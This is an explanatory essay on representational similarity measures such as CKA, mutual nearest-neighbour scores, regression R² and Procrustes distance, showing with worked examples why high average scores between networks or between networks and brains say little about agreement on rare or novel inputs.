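# Whether average representational similarity scores constrain concept divergence on rare inputs

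## What do similarity scores measure, and when do a concept and its label diverge?

A representational similarity score summarises how alike the internal activity of two systems is, such as two neural networks, or a neural network and a brain. A researcher gives both systems the same inputs, usually photographs or sentences, records the activity each input produces, and reduces the comparison to a single number, most often between 0 and 1. Neuroscientists use these scores to rank models of the visual system. Machine-learning researchers use them to find out whether networks with different designs and training data develop similar representations.

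Similarity scores are averages over the inputs in a collection, so a score can stay high even when two systems disagree on inputs that are rare or absent there. This matters because some people take a high score to mean more than similarity on average. They suggest that a network that arranges photographs much as a human brain does may have the concepts people have, and that a person may be able to describe what it has learned in ordinary words. The question is whether a high score limits how much the two systems can disagree on rare or absent inputs.

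### Representations

Each layer of a neural network represents an input as a vector, a list of numbers with one for each artificial neuron in the layer. For a brain, the numbers are the firing rates of recorded neurons or the signals from small volumes of tissue in a scanner. The vectors for n inputs form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron or tissue volume.

Comparing two such tables column by column is meaningless because they may have different numbers of columns, and even when the numbers match, hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out. Neuron 17 may respond to fur in one network and to blue sky in another. A feature may also be spread across several neurons. Networks can arrange features differently because, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Similarity of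 Neural Network Representations Revisited*, multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the matrix's inverse changes the activations but not the network's output.

A sensible score has to ignore some of these differences, but not all of them. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score that ignores them all cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs. They chose a score that is unaffected by neuron order, rotation, reflection and overall scale, but changes when some directions are stretched relative to others.

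### Three ways to score similarity

Their score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts within each system separately. For every pair of inputs one takes the dot product of the two vectors (multiply matching entries, then add), which is large when the system treats the two inputs alike. Each system now has an n-by-n table of similarities, and these tables match up entry by entry whatever the individual neurons do. Write X and Y for the two activation tables, with each column shifted to have mean zero. The linear version of the score is

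CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals a sum over all pairs of inputs: the pair's similarity in one system times its similarity in the other. The denominator rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

Two systems each process four photographs, of a pale Labrador, a black poodle, a white van and a black lorry. System A has one neuron, which is +1 for the dogs and −1 for the vehicles. System B has the same neuron and a second one that tracks colour, at +½ for pale things and −½ for black ones. CKA is 16 / (4 × √17), or about 0.97. If the colour neuron's values are +2 and −2 instead, CKA drops to 0.24, although B's first neuron responds to dogs exactly as before. CKA averages over pairs of photographs, so with 1,000 photographs each system's table of similarities has a million entries, and any one photograph contributes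 to 1,999 of them.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, wanted something more local. The exact similarity between unrelated things, they remark, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. Their mutual kNN score looks only at near neighbours. For input i, let Sᵢ be the k inputs whose vectors lie closest to it in one system, and Tᵢ the k closest in the other:

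mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

In the example with k = 1 and the weak colour neuron, both systems pair the Labrador with the poodle and the van with the lorry, so the score is 1. With the strong colour neuron, B pairs the Labrador with the van and the poodle with the lorry, and the score is 0. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and collections of about 1,000 inputs. With that many inputs, one photograph can lose all its shared neighbours and directly lower the score by just 0.001.

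Comparisons with brains more often test how well a model predicts neural responses. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) places pairing each model unit with one neuron at the strict end of a range of possible maps. Encoding regression is more permissive. It fits a map, usually linear, from the model's representation to each recorded neuron's response, then tests the map on images left out of the fit. Each neuron's raw score is the correlation r between its predicted and actual responses across those images.

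Neurons are noisy, however. The same photograph shown twice produces two different responses, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1. The best correlation that a perfect model could reach is the noise ceiling, NC. As Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, set it out, the usual brain score over m recording units is

S = (1/m) Σᵢ rᵢ / NCᵢ

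and, for responses averaged over p presentations of each image,

NC = √( s² / (s² + e²/p) )

with s² the variance of the neuron's reproducible response across images and e² the noise variance of one presentation. Suppose s² is 16, e² is 90 and the experimenter shows each image ten times. Averaging cuts the noise to 9, and the ceiling is √(16/25) = 0.8. A model that reaches a correlation of 0.6 with this neuron gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If it gets 0.5 on a second neuron, its score over the two is 0.625.

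Nobody knows s² and e² in advance, so the ceiling has to be estimated. A common method splits the presentations into two halves, computes the correlation h between the two half-averages, and applies the Spearman–Brown formula, √(2h/(1 + h)). Here h would be 16/34, or 0.47, and the formula recovers 0.8. Maier and colleagues found that common estimators underestimate the ceiling in various settings, and dividing by too low a ceiling makes a model look better than it is.

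*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark based on this kind of measurement. The version described in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) uses recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, two areas of the visual cortex, in monkeys that were shown 2,560 images. Each image was a single object pasted on a random natural background. The team fitted the map on 90% of the images, computed correlations on the other 10%, repeated this for ten splits, and took the median over sites. They then averaged the two areas' results with a score for the timing of responses and one for behaviour, so the final score doesn't show how well a model does on any single image, site or benchmark.

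Regression scores also depend on which system is used to predict the other. *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams's essay in The Transmitter, warns against confusing the two families of measures, since a network's activity may predict a brain's very well while the brain's activity predicts the network's badly. A high regression score means that the model carries the information needed to reconstruct the recordings, whereas a high CKA value means that both systems organise their information in the same way.

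### From representations to concepts

These formulas don't include concepts, so connecting a representation to a concept requires a readout, a simple function that extracts one feature or verdict from the representation. Typically, a readout is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities with a threshold. For example, the verdict is "dog" if the sum is above the threshold and "not a dog" if it is below. The model concept is the feature that a given readout extracts, considered over all possible inputs. Even a readout fitted on only a few thousand photographs returns a verdict for every possible image.

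The human label is the word "dog" together with the verdicts competent people would give when applying it. Concept divergence occurs when the model concept classifies an input differently from the human label. It is defined for each input separately, so a readout may match people on 99.9% of photographs and still diverge on a particular fox at dusk. Where competent people disagree, as they might over a wolf-dog hybrid, there is no single human verdict for the model to diverge from.

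*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA equals the normalised average alignment between two systems' best linear readouts of random targets. Each input gets an independent random target value, each system's readout is fitted with a penalty on large weights, and the alignment between the two outputs is averaged over many sets of targets. The score therefore averages over readouts as well as inputs, and the readout for "dog" is only one of them. The paper also defines the best and worst alignment over all possible targets, and either can be far from the average.

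In the four-photograph example with the weak colour neuron, CKA is 0.97 and the neighbour score is a perfect 1. Yet a readout of system B can separate pale from black without error, while no readout of system A can, because its one neuron gives the same value for the Labrador and the poodle.

A model's verdicts depend on its readout as well as its representation. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared image classifiers trained, to varying degrees, to withstand deliberately altered images. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, stronger training of this kind made the classifiers' representations more similar, but the classifiers agreed less often about what the photographs showed. The researchers traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, which is a set of readouts. Retraining that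 layer brought the verdicts closer together.

### Three kinds of unusual input

Every similarity score is computed on inputs drawn from a data distribution, which sets how likely each input is to be drawn. The distribution's support is the set of inputs that can be drawn at all. An unusual dog picture can relate to the distribution in three ways.

A rare input is one of a kind that the distribution produces with small but positive probability. If one photograph in ten thousand shows a hairless dog, a sample of 1,000 photographs has about a 90% chance of containing none. Hairless dogs still contribute slightly to the average over the whole distribution, and a large enough sample would include some.

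A novel input lies outside the support. If the collection holds only daylight photographs, a thermal-camera image of a dog has probability zero, so further sampling will never produce one. An image can be left out of the fit without being novel. For example, the 10% of images that Kubilius and colleagues held back came from the same source as the other 90%. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of test in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*. In one, they held back a random quarter of the images. In another, they fitted the map on the lower three-quarters of the contrast range and tested it on the images with the highest contrast. Researchers call this second kind of test out-of-distribution, a broader term that covers any change in the probabilities, including one that only makes hairless dogs common.

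An adversarially chosen input is one found by searching for disagreement or error, however often such inputs occur naturally. In the textbook case, someone starts with an ordinary photograph x of a dog and looks for the change δ, within a size limit, that most increases the classifier's error on x + δ. The resulting picture often looks unchanged to a person. Someone can also search real photographs and keep the ones on which two systems differ, so an adversarially chosen input may also be rare or novel.

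An average similarity score gives rare inputs little weight and novel inputs none. The rarity of an input doesn't protect against a deliberate search for disagreement. Whether the search succeeds depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find.

### The inference under test

The best-known version of the optimistic reading is Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different modalities (images or text, for example), are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models with one another, and vision models with language models, and attributed this convergence to pressures from data, tasks, model size and simplicity. On their project page, they suggest that learning algorithms might recover the shared meaning behind a word and a picture.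 They discuss brains only briefly, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brain activity. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a formal version of the hypothesis, in which all observations stem from one hidden space. Many methods in the field rest on the unstated assumption that learning recovers this space. Critics of the hypothesis include Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

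It concerns representations, and makes no promise about verdicts on particular inputs. Getting from a score to such a promise takes a chain of steps:

1. Two systems have a high similarity score on a sample of inputs.
2. Therefore they share a representation: they arrange inputs in general, and not just the sample, in nearly the same way.
3. Therefore they share concepts: the readout for "dog" picks out the same feature in both.
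4. Therefore they give the same verdict in unusual cases, the hairless dog and the thermal image included.

Inferring a shared representation from a high similarity score means generalising from an average, so the strength of the inference depends on which inputs the average covered. Inferring a shared concept from a shared representation raises a further difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a readout is active for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. It might represent "dog" and be wrong about the foxes, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk" and be right about both. If the collection of inputs contains no foxes at dusk, the two possibilities produce identical activity and therefore identical scores. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that methods that only measure how activities vary together, including those behind the Platonic hypothesis,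 cannot settle what a representation is about.

Whether two systems that share a model concept must give the same verdicts depends on what "share" means. If it means that the concept is the same over all possible inputs, their verdicts match everywhere by definition, but a similarity score on a sample is weak evidence that they share a concept in this sense. The score is much better evidence that they agree on ordinary inputs, but that agreement doesn't imply that they will agree on a rare input like the hairless dog.

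The argument also depends on what the model is compared with. Two models can agree on every hairless dog and both be wrong, since a model-to-model score includes no human judgments. A model-to-brain score compares the model with neural responses, often a monkey's, so it doesn't include human judgments either, and a further readout has to connect those responses to the word "dog". The behavioural part of Brain-Score comes closest to the human label. Kubilius and colleagues showed 1,472 people images for a tenth of a second each and had them choose which of two objects they had seen. They then correlated the pattern of people's successes and failures on 240 of the images with the model's. A model that named every object correctly would not get a perfect score, because people make mistakes at that speed. But this score, too, is a single correlation over a fixed set of images.

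Extrapolating to unusual cases matters most to people who want to infer a model's goals from its internals. A researcher who finds a readout that tracks dogs, in a machine built to keep dogs off a road, may conclude that the machine's goal is to protect dogs. But the machine acts on the model concept, while the researcher predicts its behavior from the human label. If the readout misses hairless dogs, the researcher's description will fit the machine's behavior with other dogs, but the researcher will wrongly expect the machine to keep a hairless dog off the road.

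## What does a high average guarantee about rare inputs?

A high average similarity score limits how much two systems can disagree on rare inputs, but the limit weakens as the inputs get rarer. For something as uncommon as a hairless dog, it is usually too weak to rule anything out. This follows from the arithmetic of averages, so it holds for any networks, brain areas or photographs.

### The limit on a small set of inputs

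Encoding regression is the easiest score to turn into a statement about particular inputs. Suppose a linear map predicts system B's representation from system A's. For each input, call the squared distance between the predicted vector and the actual one the mismatch. Let V be B's total variance, the average squared distance of its vectors from their mean. For the linear map with the smallest average mismatch,

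e = (average mismatch) / V = 1 − R²

where R² is the share of B's variance that the map predicts.

Now take any set of inputs with probability d, such as all the photographs of hairless dogs. The overall average has a part from the set and a part from everything else:

average mismatch = d × (average in the set) + (1 − d) × (average outside it)

Squared distances are never negative, so the part from the set cannot exceed the total. Dividing by d gives

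average in the set ≤ (e/d) × V

An R² of 0.95 means that e is 0.05. The average mismatch is then at most 25% of V on a set that holds 20% of the inputs, but the limit rises to 50 times V on a set that holds 0.1% of them. A map that ignored its input and always returned B's mean response would have an average mismatch of V, so the limit for the rarer set permits errors much larger than that map's.

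The limit reaches V when d equals e, so an R² of 0.95 gives no useful guarantee for sets that hold less than about 5% of the inputs. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) contains the same inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, where the limit exceeds 1 once the set's probability falls below the overall average. The paper also shows that the limit is exact when the quantity is 1 on a small set and 0 elsewhere, because the worst average over any larger set is then the small set's probability divided by the larger set's. The average alone therefore cannot give a tighter limit.

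A tighter limit requires knowing how the mismatch varies from input to input. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) studied a prediction model's worst average loss over any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. The worst subpopulation consists of the cases with the highest expected losses, so its average is the mean of the upper tail. When R² is 0.95, the mismatch averages 0.05 V over all photographs. If it is the same for every photograph, the worst 0.1% also average 0.05 V, but if it all falls on that 0.1%, they average 50 V.

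The worst set may also be one nobody has thought to define. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied considerably between groups defined by both age and race, in ways that grouping by either alone didn't show. Likewise, a model might match a brain on hairless dogs and on photographs taken at dusk, but not on hairless dogs at dusk.

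To guarantee a mismatch of at most 25% of V on a set with 0.1% of the inputs, R² must be at least 0.99975. For a set with one input in ten thousand, it must be at least 0.999975. Brain scores are usually correlations, which must be squared to give explained variance. A noise-corrected correlation of 0.75 with a neuron corresponds to about 56% of its reproducible variance, so e is about 0.44, and the limit is below V only for sets with more than about 44% of the inputs.

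Even where the limit is useful, it applies only to the average over a set, so the mismatch on a single input can be much larger. With an R² of 0.95 over 1,000 photographs, one photograph could have a mismatch of 50 V if the map were perfect on the other 999. This matters for adversarially chosen inputs because someone searching for disagreement needs to find only one such input.

### From CKA to the same limit

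CKA doesn't fit a map, so it takes another step to get from CKA to e. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, supply it. If linear CKA is close to 1, they prove, then rotating and rescaling A's vectors brings them close to B's. Since this is one of the linear maps that regression could have chosen, the best linear map does at least as well. When A has no more neurons than B, their result implies

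e ≤ √( 2r (1 − CKA) / D )

Here D is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions over which B's variance is spread. It equals 10 if B has ten uncorrelated features of equal variance, and less if a few of those features dominate. The number r is the rank of the difference between the two rescaled similarity tables, and is at most the total number of neurons in the two systems.

This limit is often loose. For two layers of 11 neurons each, with D = 10, a CKA of 0.95 and the largest possible r of 22, the formula gives e ≤ 0.47. With 500 neurons in each layer and D = 20, it gives e ≤ 2.2, which rules nothing out because e never exceeds 1. Another version of the limit tightens faster as CKA rises, with e shrinking in proportion to 1 − CKA, but it applies when every direction that a representation uses has at least some minimum variance, and rare concepts tend to have very little.

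A low CKA, on the other hand, doesn't imply a large mismatch. Yamins and Nayebi give an example in which two systems have the same two features, but one has M copies of the first feature and the other has M copies of the second. Each system's activity predicts the other's perfectly, but their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is about 0.2 when M is 10 and approaches zero as M grows.

### Neighbour lists

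The mutual kNN score, m, obeys a similar inequality. No input's neighbour overlap can exceed 1, so the shortfall 1 − m limits how badly the systems can do on a set with probability d:

average overlap in the set ≥ 1 − (1 − m)/d

If the average score is 0.95, any 20% of the inputs must have an average overlap of at least 75%, but a group of 5% or less may have no overlap.

Two systems can have a high average score even if they disagree completely on rare inputs. Suppose a collection of 12,100 photographs includes 121 of hairless dogs, with 11 dogs each photographed once in the same 11 places. System A puts photographs of the same dog close together, while system B puts photographs of the same place close together. With k = 10, the nearest neighbours of a hairless dog photograph are the ten other pictures of that dog in A and the ten other pictures from that place in B. The two lists have no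 pictures in common. If the systems agree on all the other photographs, the score is still 0.99.

Neither a good neighbour score nor a good CKA value guarantees the other, because the two averages depend on different properties of the distances between inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) considers two systems whose distances differ but rank in the same order. Their neighbour lists are identical, but CKA can still be low because it depends on the sizes of the distances. Small random errors in the distances, however, barely change CKA. By the paper's approximation, errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the overall spread of distances lower it by only 0.005. Errors of that size can still reorder an input's closest neighbours, whose distances often differ by much less than the overall spread.

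### New distributions and novel inputs

Suppose a researcher scores two systems on photographs from one street camera and then moves the camera elsewhere. Some kinds of photograph become more common and others less so. If no kind becomes more than c times as common, every mismatch counts at most c times as much in the new average as in the old one, and

average mismatch under the new distribution ≤ c × e × V

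with V still measured at the old location. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, call this condition a bounded likelihood ratio and use it to analyse how well a model fitted on one distribution predicts on another. With an R² of 0.95 and c equal to 5, the average mismatch at the new location is at most 25% of V. If hairless dogs go from one photograph in a thousand to one in ten, c is at least 100 and the limit is at least 5 V.

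The extreme case is to keep only the photographs of hairless dogs. Each one then becomes 1/d times as common, so c is 1/d and the inequality gives the e/d limit again.

Ma and colleagues also study a weaker condition, under which some inputs may become vastly more common as long as the average of the squared ratio stays finite. Their theorems about learning need only this condition and the assumption that the function to be learned is smooth in a particular sense, but the condition doesn't guarantee that an R² will hold on a new distribution. All the mismatch could lie on the inputs whose frequency rises the most, which could make the average mismatch under the new distribution arbitrarily large.

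Refitting the linear map at the new location doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the refitted map is the best one available there. *On the Power of Multitask Representation Learning in Linear MDP* (2021) proves a version of the limit for refitted maps. It replaces the condition on densities with a milder one on covariances, the average products of the two systems' features. If the old covariances are at least α times the new ones in every direction, the new mismatch after refitting is at most 1/α times the old mismatch. So a change of location may be harmless even if it makes some photographs far more common, as long as it doesn't greatly increase the features' variance in any direction.

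Novel inputs have probability zero under the old distribution, so no finite c covers them, and the scores don't constrain how a system responds to them. If the collection holds only daylight photographs, then for any system B we can build a system B′ that responds identically to daylight photographs and arbitrarily to thermal images. Every average over the collection is the same for both systems, so they get the same CKA, R² and neighbour scores, even if B recognises dogs in thermal images and B′ mistakes them all for lorries.

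Even a perfect score does not by itself guarantee that two representations match on every input. As Yamins and Nayebi point out, a perfect score on a finite sample generally guarantees a match only on the inputs in that sample, and perfect CKA over a whole distribution implies equality "almost everywhere", or outside a set of probability zero. Equality extends to every relevant input if the representations are continuous and the distribution gives some probability to every region of those inputs. But continuity is an assumption about the systems that the score does not establish.

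### An example with a rare concept

The limits above describe the worst case, which may seem contrived. A simple example comes very close to it.

In a large collection of photographs, one in a thousand shows a hairless dog, another one in a thousand shows a hairless cat, and none shows both. Systems A and B each have 11 neurons. Ten are the same in both systems and respond to ordinary properties such as size and colour. These ten are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a variance of 1. In A, the eleventh neuron's activity is 5 for hairless cats and 0 otherwise, and in B it is 5 for hairless dogs and 0 otherwise. In both systems, the eleventh neuron is uncorrelated with the other ten.

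Each rare neuron has a variance of 5² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.025. The two neurons are never active together, so their average product is zero. Subtracting the product of their means, 0.005 × 0.005, gives a covariance of −0.000025 and a correlation of about −0.001.

For linear CKA, one squares and adds the covariances between A's neurons and B's, then divides by the same sum within each system (the denominator takes the square root of each sum, and here the two sums are equal). The ten common neurons contribute 1 each. Between the systems, the rare neurons contribute less than a billionth. Within each system, the rare neuron contributes 0.025², or about 0.0006. So

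CKA ≈ 10 / 10.0006 ≈ 0.99994

For regression, the total variance V is 10.025. The best linear map predicts the ten common neurons perfectly and almost nothing of B's rare neuron. So

R² ≈ 10 / 10.025 ≈ 0.9975

The neighbour score is also high. Suppose the ten common features follow normal distributions, and a sample of 1,000 photographs contains one hairless dog and one hairless cat. With k = 10, an average photograph appears on ten neighbour lists. The hairless cat drops off nearly all of its lists in A, and the hairless dog drops off nearly all of its lists in B. About 20 of the 1,000 lists therefore share nine entries instead of ten, which gives a score of about 0.998.

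On a photograph of a hairless dog, B's rare neuron has an activity of 5, while the map predicts about 0.005. The squared difference is about 24.95, or 2.49 times V. The e/d limit for this set is 0.00249/0.001, which is also 2.49, so the two systems disagree about hairless dogs almost as much as their R² allows.

Now let each system's readout return "yes" when its rare neuron's activity exceeds 2.5. Both readouts return "no" on 99.8% of photographs and disagree on the remaining 0.2%. Suppose B's neuron is correctly labeled "hairless dog", and a researcher transfers the label to A's neuron because CKA is 0.99994. The transferred label will be right for nearly every photograph in the collection but wrong for every hairless dog. Using a different linear readout of A would not fix this, because none of A's 11 neurons has a correlation above 0.001 in absolute value with the presence of a hairless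 dog.

A sample may not show even this small loss. There is about a 14% chance that 1,000 photographs include no hairless animal, and then all three scores equal exactly 1.

CKA is higher than R² here because of how it weights variance. Replacing a single principal component of a dataset (a direction in which its activity varies) with noise of the same variance lowers CKA by an amount that grows with the square of that component's variance, as Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. In the example, the rare neuron has 1/40 of a common neuron's variance, so it has about 1/1,600 of the weight in CKA.

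Rarity therefore matters because it lowers a feature's variance. A feature that has activity h with probability d, and is zero otherwise, has variance h² × d × (1 − d). For the rare neuron to have as much variance as a common one, its activity on hairless dogs would have to be about 32 instead of 5. CKA would then drop to 0.91, and the disagreement would be easy to notice.

Common features can have low variance too. Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient ascent until their similarity score against recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1. In one experiment, the monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. The researchers tried to decode which of the two it was from the optimised numbers. When they had optimised CKA, or linear regression without regularisation or cross-validation, decoding was less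 accurate from the numbers than from the recordings, even at scores near 1. Which feature to attend to was a basic part of the task, so even a common variable can be poorly captured when the score is high.

### The average over readouts

CKA's second average, the one over readouts, can conceal disagreement about a concept even when its inputs are fairly common.

The average here is the one Harvey and colleagues identified, the average alignment between two systems' best linear readouts of random targets. The alignment for one set of targets is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of the two readouts' outputs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats this interpretation as established and adds that such measures were never meant to show that two systems work by the same mechanism.

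The penalty on large weights makes a readout's output strong in directions where the representation has high variance and weak where it has low variance. In the example, nearly all of the average comes from the ten common neurons. The rare neurons have about 0.006% of the weight in the average, so CKA can fall by at most that much when they disagree completely.

Random targets also have little in common with human concepts. A concept such as "dog" assigns the same value to thousands of related photographs, while an independent random target is as likely to separate two nearly identical pictures as to group them. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula, in which the average alignment is

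Tr(Kx Kz Ky)

Here Kx and Ky are the two systems' similarity tables, normalised according to the penalty. Kz describes which targets are likely to occur together on which inputs, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Ordinary CKA treats all targets alike, but a researcher who cared about hairless dogs could put all the weight on that target, and the formula would give the alignment for it alone.

One can also look for the target on which the systems agree least. Among all targets of length 1, Harvey and colleagues show, the lowest alignment is the smallest eigenvalue of

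½ (Kx Ky + Ky Kx)

and the highest alignment is the largest eigenvalue. If a matrix merely stretches or flips a vector without otherwise turning it, the factor by which it does so is an eigenvalue. In the example, with the penalty scaled so that the best alignment is 1, the worst is about −0.0000003.

That number is hard to interpret, because alignment depends on how strong the two readouts are as well as on whether they match. Alignment is near zero when either readout is weak. It is exactly zero for a target that has the same value on every input, because the columns have mean zero and so neither system can reproduce a constant. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore never above zero, even for two identical systems.

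Dividing by the lengths of the two outputs fixes the problem and gives a cosine, which is 1 if the outputs are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. When the target is "hairless dog", B's readout responds to hairless dogs as it should. A's readout is about a thousand times weaker and responds to the absence of hairless cats. The cosine between the outputs is about 0.001 for this target, even though the same two systems have an average agreement of 0.99994 over random targets.

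Changing the penalty changes how much a weak feature counts. In Harvey and colleagues' framework, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), another common way of comparing representations, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This gives every direction the same importance. The average squared canonical correlation in the example is 10/11, or 0.91, so disagreement about one of the 11 concepts noticeably lowers the score. But directions that contain only noise count equally too, and in a layer with 500 independent directions, disagreement about one concept would lower the score by only 0.002.

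*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance that caps the root-mean-square gap between two systems' ridge readouts, which are linear readouts fitted with a penalty λ on large weights. The same cap holds for every target whose root-mean-square size is at most 1.

This guarantee is more useful for rare concepts than a high CKA, even though the gap is still an average over inputs. A target that is 1 on a set with probability d and 0 elsewhere has size √d, so its squared gap, averaged over all inputs, is at most d times the squared GULP distance. The average over the set alone is at most 1/d times the average over all inputs, so the factors of d cancel. The two systems' readouts for "hairless dog" can therefore differ on hairless dogs by at most the GULP distance, in root mean square, however rare the dogs are.

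The penalty weakens this guarantee. When each system's total variance is scaled to 1, the rare neuron's variance is 0.0025. With λ set to 0.01, a value that Boix-Adserà and colleagues use to compare networks on ImageNet, B's readout on a hairless dog is about 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01), or 0.2, and A's is about 0. The target is 1. The GULP distance between the systems is 0.28, which allows a gap of this size, whereas a distance of 0.01 would have ruled it out. But if a concept is represented so weakly that both readouts return less than 0.01 on it, even a distance of 0.01 guarantees nothing. The guarantee also requires the distance over the whole distribution, which cannot be measured from a sample without hairless dogs.

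### What Procrustes distance adds

Another way to reduce the weight of common features is to compare the vectors themselves. The Procrustes distance P is what remains of the distance between two sets of vectors after one rotates or reflects one set to bring it as close as possible to the other. With each system's total variance scaled to 1, P² runs from 0 to 2. Harvey and colleagues proved that

P⁴/R ≤ (average squared gap between readouts) ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

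where the average is again over random targets, with CKA's penalty on weights. R is the participation ratio of the difference between the two similarity tables. It is never less than 2, and it is large when the systems differ a little in many directions.

A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small average gap between readouts, but if R is large, the average gap can be tiny while the Procrustes distance is large. In the example with one rare neuron in each system, R is 2, P² is 0.005 and the average squared gap is about 0.00001.

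The difference is much larger with more rare concepts. Suppose each system keeps the ten common neurons but has 100 rare ones, each active on its own 0.1% of photographs. None of these 200 sets of photographs overlap, so on 20% of photographs one system has an active concept neuron that the other lacks. R is now about 200 and P² rises to 0.40, but the average squared gap is still about 0.0008.

These are the scores for the two versions of the example. The angular Procrustes score is P rescaled so that 1 means a perfect match, and the neighbour scores are for samples of 1,000 photographs with k = 10.

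| | One rare concept per system | 100 rare concepts per system |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a rare concept | 0.2% | 20% |
| Linear CKA | 0.99994 | 0.994 |
| R² of the best linear map | 0.9975 | 0.80 |
| Mutual kNN score | about 0.998 | about 0.8 |
| Angular Procrustes score | 0.955 | 0.59 |
| Average squared canonical correlation | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With 100 rare concepts in each system, the two systems agree on none of them, and CKA is still above 0.99.

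Cloos and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they optimised two scores at once against the recordings from the monkeys attending to colour or motion. Whenever the angular Procrustes score was high, CKA was also high, but they could produce a high CKA with a much lower Procrustes score.

Procrustes distance is thus the stricter test, but it also sums squared distances over all inputs. A rotation is one of the maps that regression could choose, so e is at most P², and the mismatch on a set with probability d is at most P²/d times V. With one rare concept in each system, this bound allows an average mismatch on hairless dogs of five times V, twice what the R² allows.

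## How high are the scores in practice, and what do they miss?

An R² or neighbour score of 0.95 guarantees nothing useful about a set that contains less than 5% of the inputs, and published scores are often well below 0.95. Neighbour scores between image models and text models are so low that they guarantee nothing useful even about sets that contain most of the inputs.

### Images and their captions

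In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the images' captions. They used the mutual kNN score, with k = 10, to compare each image's 10 nearest neighbours among the images with its caption's 10 nearest neighbours among the captions.

Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, because nobody knew in advance which layers would match. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with the vision models. They took this trend as evidence of convergence, but the trend was weak when they measured similarity with CKA instead.

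Scores can trend upward and still be low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Back into Plato's Cave* with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters. The neighbour score was 0.135, so an image and its caption shared an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01.

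A score of 0.135 could arise if 13.5% of the inputs shared all ten neighbours and the other 86.5% shared none. The neighbour inequality therefore guarantees some overlap only for sets that hold more than 86.5% of the inputs. For a set with 95% of them, it guarantees an average overlap of at least 9%. The score is easier to interpret with k = 1, because it is then the fraction of inputs that have the same nearest neighbour in both models. That fraction was 0.058, or about 59 of the 1,024 inputs.

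Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, to see whether similarity scores keep rising as language models improve, as the original trend suggests. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones. Their similarity scores with DINOv2 levelled off, and the line predicted those scores worse than their mean did. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

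### Larger collections

An input's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the collection. Among 1,024 images, the closest match for a hairless dog may be a poodle or a piglet, and two models can agree on that match simply because the collection contains nothing closer.

Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 inputs but searched for their neighbours in larger collections. With 15 million images and captions, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. At k = 10, an input that shares even one neighbour has an overlap of at least 0.1, so an average of 0.008 means more than 90% of the inputs shared none.

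They give the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both neighbours are sensible, but they don't match.

The larger collection is also a better test of rare concepts. If one image in ten thousand shows a hairless dog, a collection of 1,024 will usually have no others to be its neighbours, but a collection of 15 million would have about 1,500. Only then can the score measure whether both models group hairless dogs together, and at that level of detail Koepke and colleagues found almost no agreement between images and text.

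The fall occurred with different models and layers. It also persisted when the researchers replaced the captions of a million images with descriptions of about 500 words, although these raised the scores.

Scores between models of the same modality fell by a factor of two at most as the collection grew, compared with a factor of about 50 for images and text at k = 1. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbour for 59–62% of inputs, whatever the size of the collection, and two sizes of DINOv2 did for 35–45%. Although the DINOv2 scores were fairly stable, the two models still had different nearest neighbours for more than half the images.

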